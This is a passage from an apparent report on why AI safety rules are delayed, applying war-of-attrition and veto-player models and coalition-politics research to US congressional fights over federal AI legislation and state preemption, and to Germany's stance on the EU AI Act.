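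The earlier result that known costs remove delay applies when one side is visibly weaker and both expect it to give in. In the example the parties are equally strong, so neither has reason to expect the other to concede first. If one could convince the other that it would never concede, the other would pay the $80 million immediately. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988) proves that the game with known costs always has outcomes in which one side concedes immediately, whether or not it also has outcomes in which both sides wait for a random time.

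In the known-cost version, the party that loses more concedes at a lower rate, which is hard to believe of real negotiators. Each party must concede at a rate that balances the other's cost, so if one loses $10 million a month and the other $5 million, the first concedes at a rate of 5/60 a month and the second at 10/60. In the equilibrium that Alesina and Drazen studied, where costs are private, the party that loses more always concedes first.

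But their version doesn't give a unique answer either. They looked only at the outcome in which both groups follow the same rule, and mentioned that there are others, including some in which one group concedes at once. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026) showed in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* that the game generally has a continuum of equilibria. The model can therefore explain why sensible parties put up with a costly delay, but it can't predict how many months a particular bill will take.

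### What the statistical studies found

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, tested several implications of the model on yearly data from developed and developing countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a country as in crisis if its deficit was at least 4.75% of GDP or its inflation was at least 14.05%. Each cutoff marks the worst quarter of the observations. They then estimated how far the deficit or inflation fell over the next one to four years, and whether it fell further under some governments than others. They allowed for fixed differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year.

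A crisis should bring reform forward because it makes waiting more painful. Governments that an opposition can't easily block should also act sooner, since fighting them is difficult or hopeless. The results for deficits support both predictions. The table shows the estimated deficit cut in the year after a crisis, combining the effects of the crisis and the type of government.

| Type of government | Cut in the deficit, in percentage points of GDP |
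|---|---|
| Voters elect the president directly | 3.4 |
| The legislature chooses the president | 1.5 |
| One party holds the executive and a majority in the legislature | 2.7 |
| No such majority | 1.6 |
| Executive with the fewest constraints | 3.7 |
| Executive with the most constraints | 1.4 |

The advantage of a single-party majority in a crisis was gone after three years, although such governments cut deficits more over the longer run whether or not there was a crisis. On inflation, directly elected presidents again did better, but the number of constraints on the executive made no statistically detectable difference. Countries with proportional representation, where a single party rarely wins a majority, reduced inflation more than others after a crisis, although one would expect the opposite from the model.

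New governments cut deficits more, by an extra 0.1 to 0.2 points of GDP for each additional year left in their term, but inflation showed no such pattern. In the model, an election can end a war of attrition by revealing which side is stronger, so just before one, both sides have reason to hold out and see who wins. Alesina and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is hard to tell apart from a simpler one, that politicians avoid unpopular cuts shortly before elections.

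The finding on crises needs some caution too, because a country with an unusually large deficit will often have a smaller one the following year even if its government does nothing. Part of the estimated effect may be this ordinary rebound. Alesina and colleagues also point out that without a crisis there would be nothing to stabilise, which makes cause and effect difficult to separate. An earlier study by Allan Drazen and William Easterly found that crises led to improvement in inflation but not in deficits, whereas Alesina and colleagues found disproportionately large cuts once deficits exceeded 10.6% of GDP.

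If parties learn about each other by waiting, reform should also become more likely the longer a problem has lasted, but the evidence does not support this. In *Why Do Many Disinflations Fail?*, Hamann and Prati (2002) examined 51 attempts to bring down inflation of more than 40% a year. High inflation just before an attempt made success more likely, in line with the finding on crises, but a long history of high inflation made failure more likely. Alesina and colleagues take this to mean that the passage of time did not make reform more likely.

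The data don't quite support that. Hamann and Prati studied 51 attempts that had already begun, and included one only if inflation fell by at least a quarter in its first year. Their study therefore shows which reforms lasted, not how long countries waited before starting one. They attribute the effect of a long history of inflation to practices such as indexation, which make inflation harder to stop. Alesina and colleagues add that indexation makes inflation easier to live with and so prolongs the war of attrition. This may well be true, but it makes the model harder to refute, because a long wait could then be a reason to expect either an early reform or a late one.

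Hamann and Prati doubted the model because of a different result. In *Beating Inflation* (2003), a summary of the study, they reported that attempts under more polarised governments were more likely to succeed. They thought this might reflect "national unity" governments, in which the major parties agree to cooperate, and questioned a model in which one party ends up bearing all the costs. But the burden can still be unequal when parties cooperate. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in an earlier version of their paper, noted that a national unity government carried out Israel's successful reform of July 1985, and that its programme differed from earlier failed ones mainly in placing a heavier burden on labour.

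Castro measured the length of the delay in ten countries with chronic inflation between 1957 and 1999 by counting the quarters of high inflation before a reform began or inflation subsided. Countries with more fragmented legislatures waited longer. This fits a war of attrition, but more parties in a legislature can also mean more vetoes, which could slow a reform even if nobody was waiting for a rival to give in.

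### Which AI disputes fit

All of these studies concern budgets and inflation. Alesina and Drazen thought their argument extended to any efficient reform that distributes its costs unequally, such as opening a country to trade, and economists have since applied similar models to committees that set technical standards. Whether the argument extends to AI rules depends mainly on whether waiting hurts every party whose consent is needed. Inflation hurts almost everyone, because almost everyone uses money, but the lack of an AI safety rule often doesn't hurt all the parties who must agree to one.

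The model is a poor fit for a dispute over whether to impose audits or other duties above a compute threshold, because a developer that would have to pay for an audit saves that money until the rule passes. In the worked example, one party's loss of $5 million a month would become a saving. That party would never concede, however small the chance that the other side gives in. If the rule's supporters know this, they can't win by outwaiting the developer. They must either accept terms close to the developer's or find a way to pass the rule without its consent.

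Under these conditions, a safety rule is likely to be weakened early or stalled indefinitely, and developers are unlikely to give in after a long contest. California's experience looks more like weakening, since the much milder SB 53 became law a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. He had his own objections to SB 1047, so the companies' patience was at most part of the reason for the milder law.

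The model fits better where companies also lose by waiting. The clearest case is the proposal in the United States to adopt federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. Without a federal law, developers must meet different duties in several states, and supporters of regulation lose too because most states have no comparable law. Both sides might therefore prefer almost any federal law to none, while disagreeing about how strict it should be. Neither can be sure how much the other minds waiting. Companies have reason to exaggerate how easily they can live with the state laws, and campaigners have reason to seem willing to hold out for a stricter bill.

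Even here, the model fits only partly. New York copied much of California's law, which made the differences between states easier to live with, as indexation does with inflation. State politicians who prefer their own laws to a federal one gain from every month of disagreement, and their allies in Congress may act accordingly. The parties can also change how the cost is shared by raising a threshold, lowering a fine or using public money to pay for part of an audit, whereas α is fixed in the model.

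In the Senate's AI safety talks of 2026, senators from both parties called the danger urgent but could not agree on a text. In this respect the talks resembled a war of attrition. They stalled in the weeks before the November election, when, under that model, both sides have a reason to wait. But the senators themselves probably lost little by waiting. If an AI system causes a disaster because Congress was slow, most of the harm will fall on other people. A senator loses by the delay only if voters, donors or colleagues hold it against him or her. A crowded calendar could also explain the timing, and the disagreement continued after the election.

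When the European Union decided to postpone its high-risk duties, waiting hurt the side that wanted the postponement. The duties would begin on schedule unless the institutions agreed to change the date, so anyone who wanted them on time could let the deadline pass. Under the basic model, defenders of the original date should have held out. Yet the institutions agreed on a law that combined the postponement with new prohibitions. A party can accept a loss on one issue in return for a gain on another, but the basic model excludes such trades because the parties have only a single cost to divide.

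Whether delay hurts both sides is harder to judge when the parties are governments. Two states that both fear a catastrophe from an unrestrained AI race may each want the other to restrain its companies first. If each month without an agreement would leave both worse off, they are in a war of attrition. But a government that believes its companies are ahead may think it benefits from the delay, and would then have no reason to concede.

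The finding that crises speed up reform doesn't automatically apply to AI. A burst of inflation makes delay more harmful for nearly everyone, including the groups blocking reform. An AI accident, such as one of the 2026 incidents, may make delay more harmful mainly for the public. It would weaken a developer's resistance only if the developer also lost customers, faced lawsuits or came to expect a harsher law later.

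## How voting rules and the number of vetoes set the pace: the United States Congress

A costly rule can also fail when no one is waiting for a rival to give in. A bill can't pass if it needs the consent of a party that prefers the present law to everything the others propose, however well each side knows the other's costs. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this point into a general theory, most fully in *Veto Players* (2002). He defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the law. The more veto players a country has, and the further apart their positions are, the harder its laws are to change.

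### Four parties on a line

Suppose every possible AI safety rule lies on a line from 0 to 10, where 0 means no duties at all and 10 means the strictest rule on offer. The default is 0. Each party has an ideal point and prefers rules closer to it. A party whose ideal is x accepts any rule up to 2x, because 2x is as far from its ideal as the default is. For example, a party whose ideal is 2 finds a rule of 4 no worse than having no rule.

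Suppose three parties have ideals of 2, 5 and 8. If all three must agree, they can adopt at most 4, because the least keen party, at 2, would reject anything higher. The result depends on who writes the text, since the party at 2 would propose 2 and the party at 8 would propose 4. If two votes out of three are enough, the parties at 5 and 8 can adopt 5. That rule is stable because two of the three parties would vote against a change in either direction.

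If a fourth party with an ideal of 0 joins, it accepts only the default, so unanimity produces no rule even though three of the four parties want one. A fourth party with an ideal of 3 would make no difference, because it would accept anything up to 6 and the party at 2 already limits the rule to 4. The number of vetoes is therefore an unreliable guide to how strict a rule can be. Ten parties that all want at least 5 can adopt a stricter rule than two parties can if one of the two wants only 1.

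Once a strict rule is law, the same vetoes can block attempts to weaken it. The table shows what each party accepts if the default is 0 and if a rule of 6 is already law.

| Party's ideal | Accepts if the default is 0 | Accepts if the default is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only 0 | 0 to 6 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 6 |
| 5 | 0 to 10 | 4 to 6 |
| 8 | 0 to 10 | 6 to 10 |

Unanimity makes a strict rule hard to repeal as well as hard to pass, because any party can block a change. With a default of 6, the original three parties can't agree unanimously on any change, since the party at 8 refuses any weaker rule and the other two refuse any stricter one. If two votes are enough, the parties at 2 and 5 can weaken the rule to 5, or even to 4 if the party at 2 writes the text.

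The theory predicts whether a rule can pass and how strict it can be, but not how many months the talks will take. A blocked rule stays blocked until an election replaces a veto player, an event changes someone's preferred policy, or the default changes.

### What the studies of law-making found

Tsebelis tested the theory in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) by counting the significant laws on working time and working conditions that fifteen West European countries passed between 1981 and 1991. Governments passed fewer of these laws when the governing parties' positions were further apart. In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (2000), Heiner Schulz and Thomas König measured how quickly the European Union passed laws. Proposals from the European Commission became law faster when national governments could decide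 by qualified majority than when they needed unanimity. They became law more slowly when the European Parliament had a larger role.

The evidence is weaker for the United States. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew listed 267 important laws that Congress passed between 1946 and 1990. Each two-year Congress passed an average of 12.8 of these laws when one party held the presidency and both chambers, and 11.7 when control was divided. Mayhew concluded that divided control mattered little.

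Mayhew's count leaves out the bills that failed. Sarah Binder tried to include them in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999). She used newspaper editorials to list the issues facing Congress between 1947 and 1996, then calculated the share left unresolved. That share was higher when the two chambers disagreed more and when fewer members held moderate views, much as the theory predicts. But Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg reran her analysis in *Comparing Legislators and Legislatures* (2008), using scores that place members of both chambers on the same scale, and found no evidence that these factors mattered. Binder's period contains only 25 Congresses, so even a real effect could be hard to detect.

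None of these studies separates laws that impose costs on identifiable companies from other laws. They give some reason to expect Congress to pass fewer important laws when veto players are far apart on policy, but they don't estimate how much longer a costly law would take.

### Where a federal bill can stop

A federal bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Senate rules also let opponents prolong debate on a bill, a tactic called the filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

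A committee normally has to approve a bill before it reaches the floor. A committee chair isn't strictly a veto player, because in the House, for instance, 218 members can sign a petition to take a bill away from a committee, though such petitions seldom succeed.

The 60-vote rule matters most when the two parties want very different policies. Suppose that 56 senators have an ideal of 6 on the line from 0 to 10, and the other 44 have an ideal of 1. If 51 votes were enough, the larger party could adopt 6. Because it needs 60, it must win over four senators who accept at most 2. A president with an ideal of 0 would veto even a 2, and overriding the veto would take eleven of the 44 senators. The ideals are invented, but the 56 to 44 split is the one voters chose for the Senate of 2027.

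Under a procedure called reconciliation, the Senate can pass some budget bills by a simple majority, without the threat of a filibuster. Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A deployment fee might qualify because it raises money, but an audit requirement almost certainly wouldn't.

### The attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the main fight in Congress was over whether to stop states from regulating AI. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a reconciliation bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The count overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with another Republican collapsed. Still, the moratorium failed because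 its supporters couldn't assemble the simple majority it needed, not because of a filibuster or a presidential veto.

Supporters then turned to the annual defence bill. Congress passes one every year and neither party wants the blame for blocking it, so a clause that would fail alone can survive inside it. Members who dislike the clause must weigh it against having no defence bill, a much worse default for them. Representative Doris Matsui (2025) and her co-signatories wrote to the leaders of both chambers to oppose any attempt to revive the moratorium this way. Congress left the moratorium out of the final bill.

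President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law could override conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, disputes that a president or an agency can override state law at all. A president can issue an executive order without a vote in Congress, but a court or the next president can undo it.

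These episodes resemble the model with its default at 6. California's law already bound the largest developers, and New York's was about to. The difficulty of passing a federal law therefore protected state safety rules while delaying national ones.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The draft combined transparency duties for frontier models with provisions on cybersecurity and the workforce. It would have given the federal government's AI testing centre a basis in law and preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety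 group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Both parties attacked the preemption clause. Democrats and groups such as the trade union federation AFL-CIO said it would take away tools states were already using, while Republicans and industry groups wanted it to also cover state laws on AI deployment, according to AI Central's *Passing The Buck*. House Democrats also disagreed among themselves, with some wanting a compromise and others wanting sweeping regulation. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft, and nobody formally introduced it.

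The Democratic objection makes sense because the default, if no bill passed, included state laws that the draft would have suspended. Had the default been no rules at all, even a weak federal law would have been an improvement. The Republican objection is more puzzling, since even a narrow preemption clause should have been better for them than none. They may have expected a more generous offer later, in which case they were fighting a war of attrition as well as using a veto.

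On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter, stand-alone bill drawn from the earlier draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It applied only to developers above the 10²⁶ threshold and left out much of the draft's other material, but it kept a preemption clause. Under this clause, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate the companies that use AI systems.

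The narrower bill attracted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But some safety advocates and Democrats still objected to its preemption clause, as did state legislators from Obernolte's own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, argued that "three years is a lifetime in AI", Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

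On 19 November, after her party had won the House, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning that the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. The table shows the difference for three imaginary states with rules at 0, 3 and 6 on the line, and a federal rule at 4.

| | State A | State B | State C | Strictest rule a nationwide developer faces |
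|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Federal law replaces state laws | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Federal law is a floor | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

For someone who wants strict rules, the floor is at least as good as present law in every state, but full preemption would weaken the rule in state C. A developer that sells in all three states and follows one policy everywhere has to meet the strictest rule. Full preemption would lower that rule from 6 to 4. A floor would leave it at 6, so the developer has little reason to support a bill that sets one.

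Trahan's change therefore removed one side's objection by giving up what had attracted the other. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The revision would also raise developers' costs by requiring more incident reporting and adding disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models.

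The companies' case for a single national rule has some weight. Matt Schruers, who heads the lobby group CCIA, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data they may keep to do so. CCIA's economist also estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions. A federal floor also creates a practical problem, because someone must decide whether a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but a lower fine is "more protective" than the federal one.

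### The Senate talks and the sixtieth vote

In the Senate, Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, worked on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Aides said it built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so even a bill that all of them supported needed seven votes from outside the party.

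Cruz could have tried to get a bill through his committee on Republican votes alone, but he would still have needed those seven votes on the floor. He told Everett and Gold that the committee vote was waiting for agreement between the parties.

A deal with Klobuchar would not have guaranteed seven votes either. Maria Cantwell, the most senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, took no part in the talks at that stage and opposed preemption under a weak federal standard. Among Republicans, Thom Tillis wanted the industry to regulate itself first, after which Congress might write some of the industry's rules into law. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, doubted that the talks would produce anything the Senate could vote on, and mentioned the short calendar and his party's other priorities.

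In the model, each party knows where the proposal lies on the line, but in September 2026 most senators hadn't seen a text, so part of the delay came from drafting and ordinary scheduling. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had barely discussed AI regulation at their weekly policy lunch, even though the news was full of warnings from the companies themselves.

### Committees and the proposal for a select panel

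The main safety proposals would each give new powers to a different department. The FRONTIER Act relies on the Department of Commerce. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down. Committees generally oversee the departments whose laws they write, so the choice of department affects which committee gains influence over AI.

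House Democrats faced this overlap when they set up a party commission on AI in December 2025. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, became co-chairs because of their committee positions, according to the Office of Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* reported that after the 2026 election Lofgren was in line to chair the Science Committee and named AI among her legislative priorities.

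Several senators proposed a single panel to deal with the problem. In September 2026, Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, called for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) took up the idea on 19 November in a letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers and included it in his AI plan (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

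Current and incoming committee leaders were less supportive of a select committee on AI. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Bernie Sanders, who expected to chair the committee on health and labour, didn't endorse the idea. Lau and colleagues noted a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had declined in October to rule one out.

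Self-interest probably explains some of this resistance, but a chair can also have better reasons. Existing committees have staff who know the departments concerned, and a new panel would spend its first months hiring.

A select committee could speed up legislation if it alone could send AI bills to the floor, because a bill would then have to clear one committee instead of several. Hickenlooper, however, wrote that his committee could "complement" the others, and Van Hollen said that his would leave their legislative responsibilities alone, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. Such a committee could hold hearings and draw attention to AI, but bills would still have to pass through the existing committees. Committee chairs are therefore most likely to accept the version that would remove the fewest obstacles.

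### The midterm election and the lame-duck session

The election of November 2026 gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. From 3 January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Their committees will be able to subpoena witnesses and documents, as Hendrix and Jackson noted in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). A subpoena doesn't need 60 Senate votes or the president's signature, so investigations of AI companies can start much sooner than Congress can pass new laws.

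A law still needs the support of at least four Republican senators, and more if any Democrat objects. Van Hollen supported a change to Senate rules that would move some bipartisan bills from committee to a floor vote faster, but those bills would need a two-thirds majority to pass, more than the three-fifths needed to end a filibuster. The change would help bills that few senators oppose but that lack floor time. It would do little for a costly rule that a large minority dislikes. Van Hollen also promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation within 100 days. On 1 December the Democrats re-elected Schumer instead, and he had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

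The old Congress stayed in office until January, in what Americans call a lame-duck session. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change the federal permitting process and protect households and businesses from the electricity costs of data centres. Some AI-related legislation can therefore get sixty votes. But that bill benefits both those who want to build and those who pay for electricity, whereas a safety audit offers the developer much less.

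Members of both parties also tried to add stricter limits on chip exports to China to the annual defence bill, which opponents of state AI laws had tried to use a year earlier. One proposal would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had drawn attention to the company's sales there. Export controls serve national security more than AI safety in the narrower sense, but they too would cost an identifiable company a lot of money. This costly measure had support from the leaders of both parties, and its supporters could attach it to a bill that Congress was unlikely to let fail.

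The safety bills made less progress. AP reported that by 4 December lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal restrictions should preempt state ones, or on whether to create a new Senate committee.

### The president's opposition as a separate cause

Trump opposed binding restrictions on AI companies throughout this period. In September 2026 he called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and Johnson said that the companies could "self-regulate". Later that month Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord. Comparing attempts to pass AI legislation under presidents with different positions is one way to check whether Trump's opposition accounts for the whole delay.

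| Attempt | President's position | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Bills on election deepfakes, political advertising and high-risk AI, 2023–24 | Biden's administration asked for AI legislation | None became law, despite support in both parties |
| Moratorium on state AI laws, July 2025 | Trump's administration supported it | No simple majority in the Senate |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Trump wanted preemption but opposed new restrictions | Objections from both parties; nobody introduced it |
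| Senate safety talks, 2026 | Trump opposed new restrictions | No agreed text before the election |

A president's support was not enough to get AI legislation through Congress in either direction. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026), the source for the first row, partly blames Schumer's decision to hold nine private forums on AI instead of public hearings. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Republicans also controlled the House at the time, so those bills faced a divided Congress as well as the filibuster. The comparison is also rough because the AI systems of 2023 were far weaker and fewer legislators thought the matter urgent.

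Congress sent Trump no AI safety bill to veto in 2025 or 2026, but he still influenced which bills reached the floor. Republican leaders made that decision, and they had little reason to spend time on a bill he was likely to reject, or to force their members to choose between him and their voters. If he had promised in September to sign any bipartisan bill, Johnson might have found floor time for the FRONTIER Act, and Cruz might have had more room to compromise. The parties would still have disagreed about preemption, and a bill would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

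The divisions within Congress were therefore probably enough to delay a law on their own, and Trump's opposition probably made agreement harder. His opposition didn't stop every Republican, since some supported chip restrictions even though his administration had agreed a year earlier to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China.

The new Congress should make it easier to tell whether the filibuster or Trump's opposition is blocking safety bills. If a bill has majority support in both chambers but gets only 57 of the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate, the filibuster will have stopped it. If a bill passes and Trump vetoes it, his opposition will be the direct cause. An override would then need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even with every Democrat in favour.

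## Coalition cabinets: partners who must agree and then compete for votes

Parties in a coalition cabinet govern together for several years and then campaign against each other, often for some of the same voters. Republicans and Democrats in Congress can also block each other's bills, but neither has to defend the other's record at an election. Counting veto players accounts for the need for each partner's consent, but it leaves out what a partner gains from a public fight and the fact that one partner controls the ministry that writes the bill.

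Martin and Vanberg (2005), in *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review*, explain why it is hard for parties to govern together when they must later compete for votes. Partners share an interest in policies that work, but they usually gain votes at one another's expense. Each party therefore wants its supporters to see it fighting for their position, even when its leaders know they can't win. A cabinet is also too small and too busy to draft laws together, so the minister responsible for a subject normally decides the exact wording. The other partners have to find out what that minister is doing and, if necessary, correct it.

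### The path of a costly bill

Suppose a party close to business runs the economy ministry, and its coalition partner wants yearly audits for AI developers above a compute threshold. The partner's first chance to get them is the coalition agreement, in which the parties set out what they will do in office. The business-friendly party can give way without committing to much by accepting a sentence that promises "independent checks" but sets no date.

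The economy ministry then takes the lead on the bill. Its minister can wait for a study, or for other countries to go first, and nobody outside the government will notice that there is no draft yet. A party can delay a costly rule more easily here than anywhere else, because it doesn't have to vote against anything or explain itself.

Once the bill is drafted, the lead ministry consults the other ministries it affects. The finance ministry may object to the cost of a supervising office, or the justice ministry to the penalties. These objections are often reasonable, but they are also technical enough to attract little attention, which makes them useful to a party that simply dislikes the bill.

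Refusing the bill in cabinet hurts a party more, because journalists and interest groups probably know about the draft by then, and the partner can retaliate by holding up a different bill. Leaving the government would hurt it even more, and few parties would give up their ministries over an audit.

A majority coalition has the votes to pass the bill in parliament, but its members can still change it. In Germany and the Netherlands, committees cover roughly the same policy areas as the ministries, can call witnesses, and usually work behind closed doors. German committees can also rewrite a bill before it reaches the full chamber. Members of either party can therefore remove an audit requirement, or restore one the minister left out, without a public defeat for anyone.

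### How partners rewrite each other's bills

Martin and Vanberg turn this into a small model. The minister's party wants a policy at 0 and its partner wants one at X. They have agreed on a compromise at X/t, which is halfway between the two positions if t is 2. The minister introduces a draft, and the partner can either accept it or spend effort c to restore the compromise, which causes the minister's party embarrassment d. The minister's party also loses support if its draft is far from what its voters want, and the parameter a measures how much the party cares about this.

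The partner lets a draft pass if it is at least X/t − c, because correcting a smaller deviation isn't worth the effort. The minister can use that slack to shift the policy. But if the parties are far enough apart, the minister does better by introducing the party's ideal bill and letting the partner rewrite it. This happens when the partner would challenge that ideal bill and

X > t × (d + (1 + a) × c) / a.

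The table applies the model to AI rules, using the same 0-to-10 line as the Congress example, with t = 2, c = 1, d = 0.5 and a = 0.5. With these values, the switch comes at X = 8.

| Partner's ideal | Agreed compromise | Weakest draft the partner accepts | Minister's draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, a draft of 4 would pass, but the minister's party would lose 4 in policy and 2 with its voters, for a total of 6. A draft of 0 leads to a rule of 5, so the party loses 5 in policy and 0.5 from embarrassment, for a total of 5.5. The minister therefore writes a bill that the partner is certain to spend time rewriting.

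The model begins when the minister introduces a bill, so it leaves out the option of not introducing one. If the default is no rule, a minister whose party wants 0 would prefer not introducing a bill to the outcomes in the last two rows of the table. Something has to force the minister to write a draft, such as a deadline or a partner holding back a bill that the minister's party wants.

To test the model, Martin and Vanberg followed 336 government bills through the lower chambers of Germany (1983–94) and the Netherlands (1982–94). They counted how many articles parliament changed, deleted or added. They also used a survey of experts to measure how far apart the coalition partners were on each subject and how much the partners cared about it. The average draft had about eight articles, and parliament made about four changes to it, but left roughly 30% of bills unchanged.

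When disagreement within the coalition rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between bills), the expected number of changes to a bill rose by about 30%. Disagreement between the minister and the opposition had no detectable effect, although that disagreement was almost four times as large on average. The changes therefore seem to come mainly from the minister's coalition partners.

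Coalition parties also watch each other inside ministries. A party that doesn't control a ministry may get to appoint a junior minister there, who can report on what the minister is drafting. Bills from ministries with such a junior minister had about 27% fewer changes in parliament, perhaps because the partner had already dealt with its objections. This estimate is less certain than the first, because Martin and Vanberg used a one-sided test and the result would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard in a two-sided test.

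Martin and Vanberg (2020) argued in *Coalition government, legislative institutions, and public policy in parliamentary democracies* that policy should reflect a compromise among all the partners where institutions let them enforce their bargains. A strong parliamentary committee may therefore help a costly rule pass, because a party that expects to be able to fix a bad draft has less reason to stop the minister from drafting the rule.

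### Which bills have to wait

Amendment counts measure how much partners change a bill, not how long they delay it. Martin (2004) studied timing directly in *The Government Agenda in Parliamentary Democracies*, using over 800 government bills from four European democracies. Coalitions tended to begin with issues attractive to all partners and postpone less attractive ones.

This order makes sense even if nobody is trying to block a bill. Early successes build trust, and a quarrel in the first year could spoil the rest of the term. But a postponed bill can run out of time. In Martin and Vanberg's sample, 26 of the 336 bills had not reached a final vote in the lower chamber when the coalition left office. If a government has 48 months and a bill needs 15 months to get through the ministries and parliament, work on it must begin by month 33. A partner that can delay the start until month 36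 can therefore keep the bill from passing that term without having to vote it down.

In *Agenda Control and Timing of Bill Initiation*, König, Lin and colleagues argue that a minister learns what kind of partner she is facing and uses this to decide whether to introduce further bills immediately or late. One example is a motorway toll that the German parties promised in their 2013 coalition agreement. According to co-author Yordanova, the full study covers more than 25,000 government bills from 11 parliamentary democracies over 30 years.

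Neither timing study separates costly safety rules from other bills. Martin's result is about how attractive an issue is to the coalition partners, and a rule that costs companies money can appeal to all of them if their voters want it. The result is therefore a reason to expect delays to AI rules only when at least one partner dislikes them.

### Germany and the AI Act

The AI Act tested Germany's coalition of the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Free Democrats (FDP), a liberal party close to business. Because the European Commission writes the first draft of EU laws, no German minister could stop the act by declining to draft it. A coalition partner could still try to weaken the government's position on the act, or prevent it from taking one.

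In November 2023 the EU institutions were negotiating over foundation models, which can produce many kinds of output and underlie other AI products. Germany, France and Italy agreed on a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would have had to publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limits. The three governments proposed no sanctions at first, but sanctions could have been added later if developers broke the code.

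The German partners did not split publicly over this paper. Volker Wissing, the FDP's digital minister, said that Europe should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Franziska Brantner, a Green state secretary in the economy ministry, also defended the proposal, so Germany's attempt to dilute the rules had the support of two parties that often disagreed about regulation. A minister's portfolio can matter as much as party. Brantner's ministry was responsible for German industry, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reported that France and Germany wanted to protect their national champions.

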